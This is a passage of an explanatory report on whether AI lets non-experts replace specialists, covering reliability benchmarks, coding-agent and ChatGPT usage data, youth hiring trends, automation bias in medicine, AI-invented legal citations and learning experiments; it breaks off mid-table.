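A person who hands work to AI without reviewing it needs the AI to be right every time, which most tests don't measure. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested for this consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as passed only if the model was right on repeated tries and on close variants.

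For comparison, a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt would get five in a row right 86% of the time. A successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on later work. An office manager who tries an agent on one invoice and finds no mistakes has learned little about how it will handle an invoice with a slightly different layout. She would learn more by giving it the same invoice ten times, and then some variants.

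Small failure rates also add up over long jobs. In 2025 Toby Ord showed that data on AI agents fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of a task. Under this model, an agent that completes half of its ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about three hours and 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes. Agents that check and repair their own work should do better than the model predicts, but users still need to know the success rate behind a claim that an agent "can do" ten-hour tasks.

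People may not need professional training to correct an AI's visual errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. The questions are easy for people, so anyone who looked at the same picture could have corrected most of these answers. A novice reviewing an AI's work on a floor plan might notice a door that opens into a wall if she looks at the plan herself rather than relying on the AI's description, but she would be much less likely to notice that the wall can't support the roof.

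## What usage records and hiring data show

AI companies' logs and employers' payrolls record what people choose to hand over to AI at work and whom companies still choose to hire. These records cover far more people than the experiments, in which researchers chose the task, the tool and the time limit. But nobody assigned the people in the records to their tools or jobs at random, so it is harder to work out what caused what.

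### Who succeeds with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which roughly 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session the user gives about four instructions, and after each one Claude reads files, writes code and runs it.

Anthropic had a model read the transcripts and rate each user's expertise at the task, regardless of job title, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model based its ratings on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow and spots the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior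 engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

The strictest measure of the outcome was "verified success". The model had to classify the user's goal as achieved, and the transcript had to contain firm evidence of this, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's records, or the user confirming that the result was right.

| Outcome of session | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
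|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

In sessions that ran into trouble, meaning an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. All these figures come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, so experts did not do better just by choosing an easier category of task.

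Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's.

Anthropic also inferred people's occupations, where it could, from their files and vocabulary. In sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, though perhaps only because managers are more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

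Success depended much more on knowing the problem than on a background in coding, which made little difference. A working knowledge of the problem was enough to get most of the benefit. Going from novice to intermediate added about 13 percentage points of verified success, and going from intermediate to expert added at most about five. This is encouraging for outsiders who bring a problem from their own field, like the accountant with her script. It is less encouraging for the gym manager, who lacked the statistics she needed to see what the problem was.

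### How far to trust the ratings

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in finding that anyone can program with the tool and that workers still benefit from what they already know. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check them.

A more specific worry is that expertise and success are rated from the same conversation, which could link them even if knowledge made no difference. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also provide the evidence for a verified success. A user whose session goes badly may look like a novice because Claude keeps having to correct her. Novices also did worse on the looser measure, which avoids the problem with tests because it doesn't require firm evidence, but failure could still have made people look like novices. Rating expertise from each user's first message alone, or testing users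 beforehand, would help to separate users' expertise from the effects of how their sessions went.

The five-point gap between occupations may understate how much worse the average lawyer would do at an engineer's usual work. Lawyers who use a coding agent are probably more technical than most lawyers, and the scripts they want may be simpler than an engineer's.

Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after a session ended, including whether anyone used the code. If the gym manager had produced her report this way, the code would have run, she would have thanked Claude, and the session might well have counted as a verified success. The measure mostly captures whether users got what they asked for, and it can't show whether they would have noticed if they had asked for the wrong thing.

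### Work outside one's own occupation

OpenAI has tried to measure how often people use ChatGPT for another occupation's work. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analyzes a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from American users in eight occupation groups, including sales, design, law and engineering. A model matched each message with an activity in O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation does. Of the messages, 16.8% concerned another occupation's tasks, 21.8% concerned the user's own, and 61.5% were generic work such as writing emails.

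Excluding generic messages raises the share that belonged to someone else's occupation to 43.5% (16.8 of the remaining 38.6). That share was 77% for customer service staff and 75% for designers.

Many of the tasks people borrowed from other occupations are close to their own work. The most common include making marketing materials, calculating financial figures and fixing computer problems. A designer who asks for help with a flyer may be counted as doing marketing, though plenty of designers made flyers before ChatGPT. There is no figure from before AI to compare with the 16.8%, so it is unclear how much of this work is new.

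Chin and Richmond's message counts do not show that anyone replaced a specialist with AI. A message could be anything from a passing question to part of a long project. They did not observe how good the output was, whether anyone used it, whether a specialist reviewed it, or whether the user could have managed without AI. They suggest that specialists may remain critical for judgement and review.

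Among people who sent a typical number of messages, those in the smallest workspaces, with two to five ChatGPT accounts, crossed occupations slightly more often than those in workspaces with more than 100 (18.9% versus 16.3%). One possible reason is that small firms have fewer specialists to ask. If so, AI may often be replacing a guess, or no analysis at all, which is much easier to improve on than a specialist's work.

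### Fewer young recruits

So far, the workers whose job prospects have worsened are those with the least experience. If AI were replacing expertise, employers should instead become less willing to pay for experience.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use ADP payroll records to track 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month through June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or speed up. They find no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. The exposed groups now employ 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

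Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%. Young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, so the shortfall comes from reduced hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly had Claude do the task for them, and there was no similar decline where people mainly used it to help with their own work. Occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and formal training had slower growth in entry-level jobs, while those that rely on tacit knowledge had faster growth for experienced workers. This fits the idea that AI replaces what graduates learned in class before it replaces what people learn on the job. The evidence that it replaces classroom knowledge is weak,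 though, because the link between textbook knowledge and slower entry-level growth is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many workers in an occupation have degrees.

France shows a similar fall in hiring. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026, hires of people aged 21 to 29 were down 28% in the most exposed occupations, such as translation and journalism, and 7.5% in the least exposed. But departures from permanent jobs had also fallen, by 23% and 6% respectively, and when fewer people leave, employers have fewer jobs to fill. If a firm that usually loses and replaces 20 young employees a year sees departures fall by 23%, it needs to hire only about 15 to stay the same size.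 This roughly matches the central bank's overall finding that total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

The link with AI is weaker in Canada. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. It was also weaker for people without a degree, which one would not expect if AI were mainly replacing graduates. Later in the year the agency examined youth hiring and found little evidence that AI had caused its decline, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence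 AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada notes, however, that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work.

### Other reasons to hire fewer juniors

Several other changes occurred around the time ChatGPT appeared. American interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before its release. Technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Many office workers kept working from home. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that remote work weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. Perhaps this is because juniors are harder to train remotely. Recent graduates had also lost some of their education to the pandemic.

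Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. The OECD (2026), which covers mostly rich countries, says that young people's prospects began to worsen before large language models arrived and that its evidence does not show that AI is responsible. Companies' own explanations are not much help either, because, according to the French Treasury (DG Trésor), companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

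Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between them:

| Adjusted for | Employment gap at ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

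Interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this measure, and remote work explains little. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls, had found that remote work explained much more. The technology slump doesn't account for the gap either, since excluding computer occupations barely changes it and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

Education is the most serious rival explanation for the gap. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the margin of error runs from about −19 to +3, which includes zero. But adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, because if AI is best at what people learn in formal education, it should most affect jobs held by graduates. The least exposed fifth also contains no occupation where more than 35% of workers have degrees, so there are few similar jobs to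 compare.

The timing suggests that the decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs is more than a return to normal. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in these jobs rose relative to other jobs, reaching about 13 points above its earlier level by mid-2020. It then fell by about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the rise, but the decline continued for more than three years afterward.

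The size of the gap is also uncertain. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs was about 2 points and could have been due to chance. In ADP's records for the same period, it was about 13 points. The ADP sample leans towards large firms, so it may miss young people who found work at small or new ones.

Even without AI, first jobs are hard to find when few people leave their jobs and few firms hire. Indeed Hiring Lab found that Canadian hiring rates in late 2025 were 22% below their 2017–2019 average, although layoffs were also 9% lower. AI has probably made things worse for young people in some exposed American jobs, given that the decline closely tracks automated uses of AI, but the size of the effect is highly uncertain.

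### The skills in job adverts

Job adverts show what employers want in more detail than employee counts do. *Skill Deprioritization* (Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring by 1,820 listed American companies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, focusing on the skills people need to organise work. It compares companies whose jobs were more exposed to generative AI with those whose jobs were less exposed.

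The more exposed companies cut their demand for skills in dividing work into tasks by 23%, and for coordination skills by 21.3%. Demand also fell for skills in monitoring staff and handling non-routine operational problems. The researchers found no significant change in demand for skills in assigning tasks to people, designing incentives or resolving conflicts, though a small decline could have gone undetected.

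The skills that companies asked for less included dividing a goal into tasks, which is close to framing a problem, and dealing with exceptions, which is one of the things people hire specialists to do. These results do not fit well with the expectation that AI will take the routine work and leave the judgement to people.

However, the adverts date from 2022 and 2023, when companies had barely begun using these systems. Devigili and colleagues treat the changes as early signs of what firms expected AI to do. The declines grew after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which suggests that employers were paying attention to what the models could do. Their expectations could still have been wrong, and a company that stops advertising for people who handle exceptions may later find that it still needs them.

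### Why the experts' jobs may not be safe

A drop in junior employment in payroll data does not by itself show that AI can do a novice's job but not an expert's, because companies usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Suppose a firm employs 100 analysts, and each year ten leave and ten graduates replace them. AI then makes everyone more productive by the same amount, so the firm needs only 90. It can get there by hiring no graduates for a year. The number of young analysts falls sharply and every remaining senior keeps her job, even though AI is no better at junior work than at senior work.

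This can't easily explain why employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in exposed jobs kept growing, since a firm that needed fewer experienced people would presumably stop adding them. But age is only a rough guide to expertise. Some older workers may be employed because clients trust them or because they have the authority to sign off on work, and they might keep their jobs even if AI did the analysis better.

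The data also don't show who took over the work that young recruits would have done. If a senior analyst now does it with AI, her expertise has become more useful. If a salesperson does it with AI, the firm has replaced an analyst with someone from outside the field. Payroll records would show one fewer junior analyst in both cases. The ChatGPT messages suggest that people do try to use AI in place of expertise, but nobody has linked those messages to hiring decisions.

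Today's AI models may be good enough to do junior work but not to replace experts, and later ones may be able to do both. If firms cut entry-level jobs for long enough, they may run short of experts for the reason described in the apprenticeship models, whether or not AI can replace those experts.

### What pay could reveal

Pay data would help to tell these possibilities apart. If experts with AI are replacing juniors, employers should bid up experts' pay. If outsiders with AI can do what experts do, experts' pay premium should shrink, even while most of them keep their jobs. In their model, Autor and Thompson similarly distinguish automating a job's easy tasks from automating its hard ones.

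Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has changed by similar amounts in more and less exposed jobs. Average pay can be misleading, though, because it can change even when a firm's pay scale doesn't. Suppose a firm has five first-year analysts on $60,000 and five second-years on $70,000, for an average of $65,000. If it stops recruiting, a year later it will have only second- and third-years, and the average will be higher.

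To get around this, the researchers looked separately at new recruits and at people who stayed with the same employer. Starting pay for older recruits rose slightly faster in exposed jobs, as one would expect if experience were becoming more valuable. But among those who stayed, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, for older workers as well as younger ones. Both differences are small, and the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of the most exposed professions. Employers are also slow to change salaries, so the effect on pay may come later than the effect on hiring.

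Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish records of people's total earnings to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out effects larger than 1%. These estimates are unusually precise, but the surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do whole jobs. The results also don't show whether experience pays less than it did, because average earnings can stay flat while experts earn less and novices earn more.

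The most useful comparison would be between trained specialists and outsiders hired to do the same work with AI. If a company pays a statistician $120,000 and someone without statistical training $70,000 to produce the same kind of report, it must think the statistician adds something. If the two salaries converge and the outsider's reports prove just as reliable when people act on them, AI has replaced part of the statistician's expertise. Converging salaries alone wouldn't show this, because employers might not have noticed that the outsider's reports were worse.

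## Whether users notice when fluent work is wrong

An employer comparing a statistician's report with one from an outsider using AI seldom has time to redo either analysis, so she relies on easier signs, such as how well the report reads, whether it covers everything she asked for and how quickly it arrived. Those signs used to be fairly reliable, but AI quickly produces well-written, complete reports whether or not the content is sound. BCG's consultants could therefore earn high marks for a well-written case for the wrong brand.

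The same signs mislead the person using the AI. If the gym manager had tried the analysis by hand, she would probably have got stuck on which members to compare, and might have asked for help. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially among novices.

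In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, from automation bias, a tendency to adopt the advice without verifying it. They explained both by how people divide limited attention. It is sensible to spend less effort checking a machine that is usually right, but this makes its occasional errors easier to miss.

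People can also accept wrong output when it isn't fluent prose. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of cases in which machines reading heart tracings wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they gave patients unnecessary drugs. Fluency plausibly makes people more likely to accept errors, but *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

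### A prediction with nothing behind it

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* reports an experiment in which 20 professionals at a large technology company thought aloud while using GitHub Copilot, an AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes for a task from a real hiring test for data scientists, which applicants had several days to do without AI.

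They had to build a prototype to predict which employees would leave a company, using data on how people worked. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so to answer well they had to invent a reasonable stand-in and say frankly how little it could prove.

When the agent was given only the instructions, it made a mistake called label leakage. Suppose the data contain each employee's weekly hours and number of meetings with her manager. The agent needs examples of employees who left, so it labels everyone who works more than 50 hours and has fewer than two such meetings a month as having left. It then trains a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model learns the rule the agent made up, so its predictions nearly always match the labels. The report gives 95% accuracy, even though all the employees labeled as having left may still work there.

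Fifteen participants got as far as building a model. Eleven of the models had label leakage, and none of the 11 people responsible noticed.

The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on how participants rated their own data science skills and experience. They graded each notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) for completeness and for validity, meaning whether it dealt with the missing information and avoided common errors. They then held interviews to find out whether participants understood what they had made.

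| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which inputs their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks scored about 15 points higher for completeness than experts' did. Two designers scored 100% for completeness but zero for understanding. They had not realised that the data lacked the outcome, and they could not explain how their models worked. One of them had sent the agent only the instructions and a second request asking whether the result met all of the requirements.

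Three of the eight experts also scored zero for understanding. Experts with low scores had left nearly everything to the agent. One divided the job among three subagents, ran out of time before he could review the result, and explained, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." A data scientist who fully understood his work finished only an eighth of the notebook. The seven people with the best understanding completed 30% on average, while the others completed 76%.

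People who said beforehand that they trusted AI with this kind of work were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but the graders found their notebooks no more complete or valid. For a manager, their confidence would therefore have been a better guide to their attitude to AI than to the quality of their notebooks.

Most novices also overestimated how much control they would keep. Seven of the 12 were less involved than they had said they usually were with AI, and none was more involved. Among experts, three were less involved and five were more involved. The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, who had described their normal work but were then given an unfamiliar task.

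The participants then reviewed a second flawed notebook without AI. About 70% objected when the text said that the analysis left out people who had not adopted the software being studied. But nobody caught a passage that explained what a negative correlation would mean, even though the correlation in the results was −0.005, which is practically zero. Spotting this error required comparing the passage with the number it described. Even careful readers can miss this kind of error, and an agent can produce many sentences to check.

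With only 20 people from one company doing one task, the differences between experts and novices could easily be due to chance. The experts might also have found the leakage if they had been given more than half an hour. The results are stronger evidence that professionals in a hurry will submit a meaningless 95% result than that experts are only slightly less likely to do so.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

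The agent in that experiment made the mistake by itself, but researchers can learn more about how people respond to errors by planting them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with the option of consulting recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors were given the original recommendations, and the rest were given versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

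Doctors given error-free advice scored 85% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors with flawed advice got about 62% of the other three right, so they rejected or ignored many of the errors. This was partly because only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI at all, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect help that the group with flawed advice didn't get, rather than harm from the errors.

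*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below its baseline. It also cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong answers more often. Both findings would apply to someone working outside their own field.

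*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that looks separately at how much experience helps when AI is right and when it is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, next to ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had written these ratings, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

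| Mammograms rated correctly | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced radiologists appeared to be less than three percentage points more accurate than beginners when the system's ratings were correct, but about 26 points more accurate when the ratings were wrong. A hospital that tested the system on cases it handled well might conclude that a beginner would do, and would discover what experienced radiologists contributed only when the system failed. Even the experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the system had rated wrongly. However, the system erred on 12 of 40 scans, which makes it a poor model of a product that a hospital would buy.

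Results are less alarming when AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI led pathologists into an error in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so it misled them in 10% of the cases where it could have. Patients benefit from the low overall rate, which came mostly from the AI's quality and only partly from the pathologists' vigilance.

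Following AI advice can also introduce slightly more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. Time pressure did not make them follow bad advice more often, but when they followed it under time pressure, their estimates were further off.

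### How well people judge their own work

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, that tested whether people can sense that work might be wrong even when they can't find a particular error. Both used logic problems in the style of the American law school entrance exam. In the first study, people with an AI model scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

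Without AI, the weakest performers usually overrate themselves most. In Justin Kruger and David Dunning's original 1999 study, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. This difference between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared when people used AI, so the stronger performers lost much of their usual advantage in judging themselves. A likely reason is that scores now depended partly on the model, and people who know they are good at logic can't infer much from that about whether the model's answers are right.

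In the Procter & Gamble experiment, AI didn't make people overconfident, perhaps because a product idea that came easily seems less special than an answer that came with a convincing explanation.

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them, even in work they know very well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. A virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

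Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were no more accurate. Economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

These programmers probably did notice much of the bad code, because other contributors reviewed most of the finished work and the projects had very high standards. But they didn't notice how much time it took up. They may have mistaken less effort for less time. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2025 survey by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon in which office workers reported that generative AI made tasks feel mentally easier.

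The slowdown itself is out of date. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer agents, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the original programmers and 4% less for the new ones, though both margins of error include no change. The true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld tasks from the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

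METR has since looked for other ways to measure the effect:

- In early 2026 it asked 349 technical workers about their own gains. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, since people use it for things that weren't worth doing before. METR (2026) suspects that some of this is exaggeration. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. In two cases where someone had claimed at least a tenfold gain and METR could see the public results, it was confident that the person had overstated it.
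- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave everyone the same programming job and one of two models. People with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, which solves the problem of recruiting them but leaves the total gain unknown.
- METR also spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the findings, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

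AI now almost certainly speeds up many programmers, but they may be no better than before at estimating by how much. A company that relies on its employees' estimates will probably overstate the gain.

### Mistakes that someone else finds

When the user doesn't notice a problem, the next person may have to deal with it. In September 2025 BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to be useful, such as a smooth summary that leaves out the decision its readers need to make. They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and that each instance took an average of two hours to sort out.

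Over half of recipients were annoyed, 22% were offended, and nearly half came to see the sender as less creative and reliable, according to Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*.

BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. At $186 for every employee, the annual total would be $22 million, so that figure presumably applies only to the 40% who received workslop. Both of BetterUp's estimates rely on people's memories of how long they spent dealing with it. The survey also has no baseline for bad work before AI, which was already common in offices. And it misses any workslop that people didn't notice. If a colleague had believed the gym manager's report and acted on it, she would have told the researchers that she had received no workslop.

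Court decisions provide firmer evidence, because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to find mistakes and judges record them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically a citation of a case that doesn't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 such decisions by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers, who have the training and the duty to check.

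In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted to revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction fixed the more obvious error by removing the quotation marks, but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place.

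The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But an invented case is the easiest legal error to catch, since anyone can look it up. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these flaws can lose even if every case it cites is real. Only a lawyer who knows the client would notice them, and the database would not include the brief.

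### Remedies and what they cost

Looking up citations works well for catching cases that don't exist, and the Free Law Project offers a free tool that checks citations against more than 18 million in its records. Somebody still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. Specialist legal AI that searches real documents before answering is another partial fix. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that leading tools of this kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, though the products have had more than a year to improve since.

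Having the AI explain its answers has helped users catch errors less than one might expect. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians became less accurate when they received systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not prevent this. Explanations can even increase trust in a wrong answer. A reader who can't judge the answer often can't judge the explanation either, and may be reassured simply because there is one.

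Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made users decide first, wait for the answer or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but users liked them less. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared doctors who consulted AI at the start with doctors who used it for a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with AI were not clearly better than AI alone. Deciding first also means doing much of the work yourself, and it assumes that you can, but the gym manager had no opinion of her own about which members to compare.

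Training has a mixed record. The 20-hour course did not protect the Pakistani doctors, although the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving learners feedback on how they had been using AI reduced how much of their thinking they handed over to it.

Asking the AI to check its own work takes a few seconds, but it didn't alert two participants in the employee-attrition experiment to label leakage. One had agents criticise each other, and the other, one of the two designers with no understanding, had the agent compare its notebook with the requirements. Both notebooks were 100% complete. The researchers had the same problem when they used a different AI model to help grade the notebooks. Human graders had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly because it had missed problems such as leakage. Asking directly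 whether the label came from the model's own inputs might well have exposed the mistake, but only someone who knew about label leakage would think to ask.

Working slowly seemed to improve validity in that experiment, but the people who did so completed much less of the task. The five who began by exploring the data and breaking up the problem averaged 65% for validity and 18% for completeness, while the nine who pasted in the instructions averaged 51% and 82%. Four of the careful five were experts, so their knowledge may explain the better validity as much as their method does. A designer who tried to work carefully without that knowledge spent the half-hour asking the agent sensible questions about the statistics, built almost nothing, and afterwards couldn't recall the details of the answers. Someone in his position might do better to pay a data scientist for an hour.

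## Tests taken after the AI is removed

Someone who does an unfamiliar job with AI might learn from it and need less help next time. If the gym manager produced a report every month, she might pick up enough statistics to ask how members came to have the app. To find out whether people learn this way, researchers have some people practise with AI and others without it, then test everyone without it. If they assign people to the two groups at random, a difference in the final scores should come from how people practised.

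These experiments measure what people learn in an hour, or at most a few months. If the AI group does worse, its members have usually learned less than the others, though they may still know more than when they started. That is a failure to acquire skill rather than deskilling. Researchers have looked for deskilling in other ways, such as comparing doctors' colonoscopies before and after the doctors began using AI.

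### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. One task was a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran. All the programmers used Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio. Half had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone could search the web.

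On a quiz about Trio taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged about 50% and the others about 67%. AI users scored lower at every level of programming experience. All the AI users finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI did not, but the AI users were not significantly faster on average. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin looked at question types only after the fact, but they plausibly attribute this gap to the errors programmers ran into during the tasks. The typical programmer without AI ran into three, and the typical AI user ran into one. Some of these errors were instructive because fixing them took some understanding of how Trio works, such as the error that appears when a programmer starts a job and forgets to make the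 program wait for it.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
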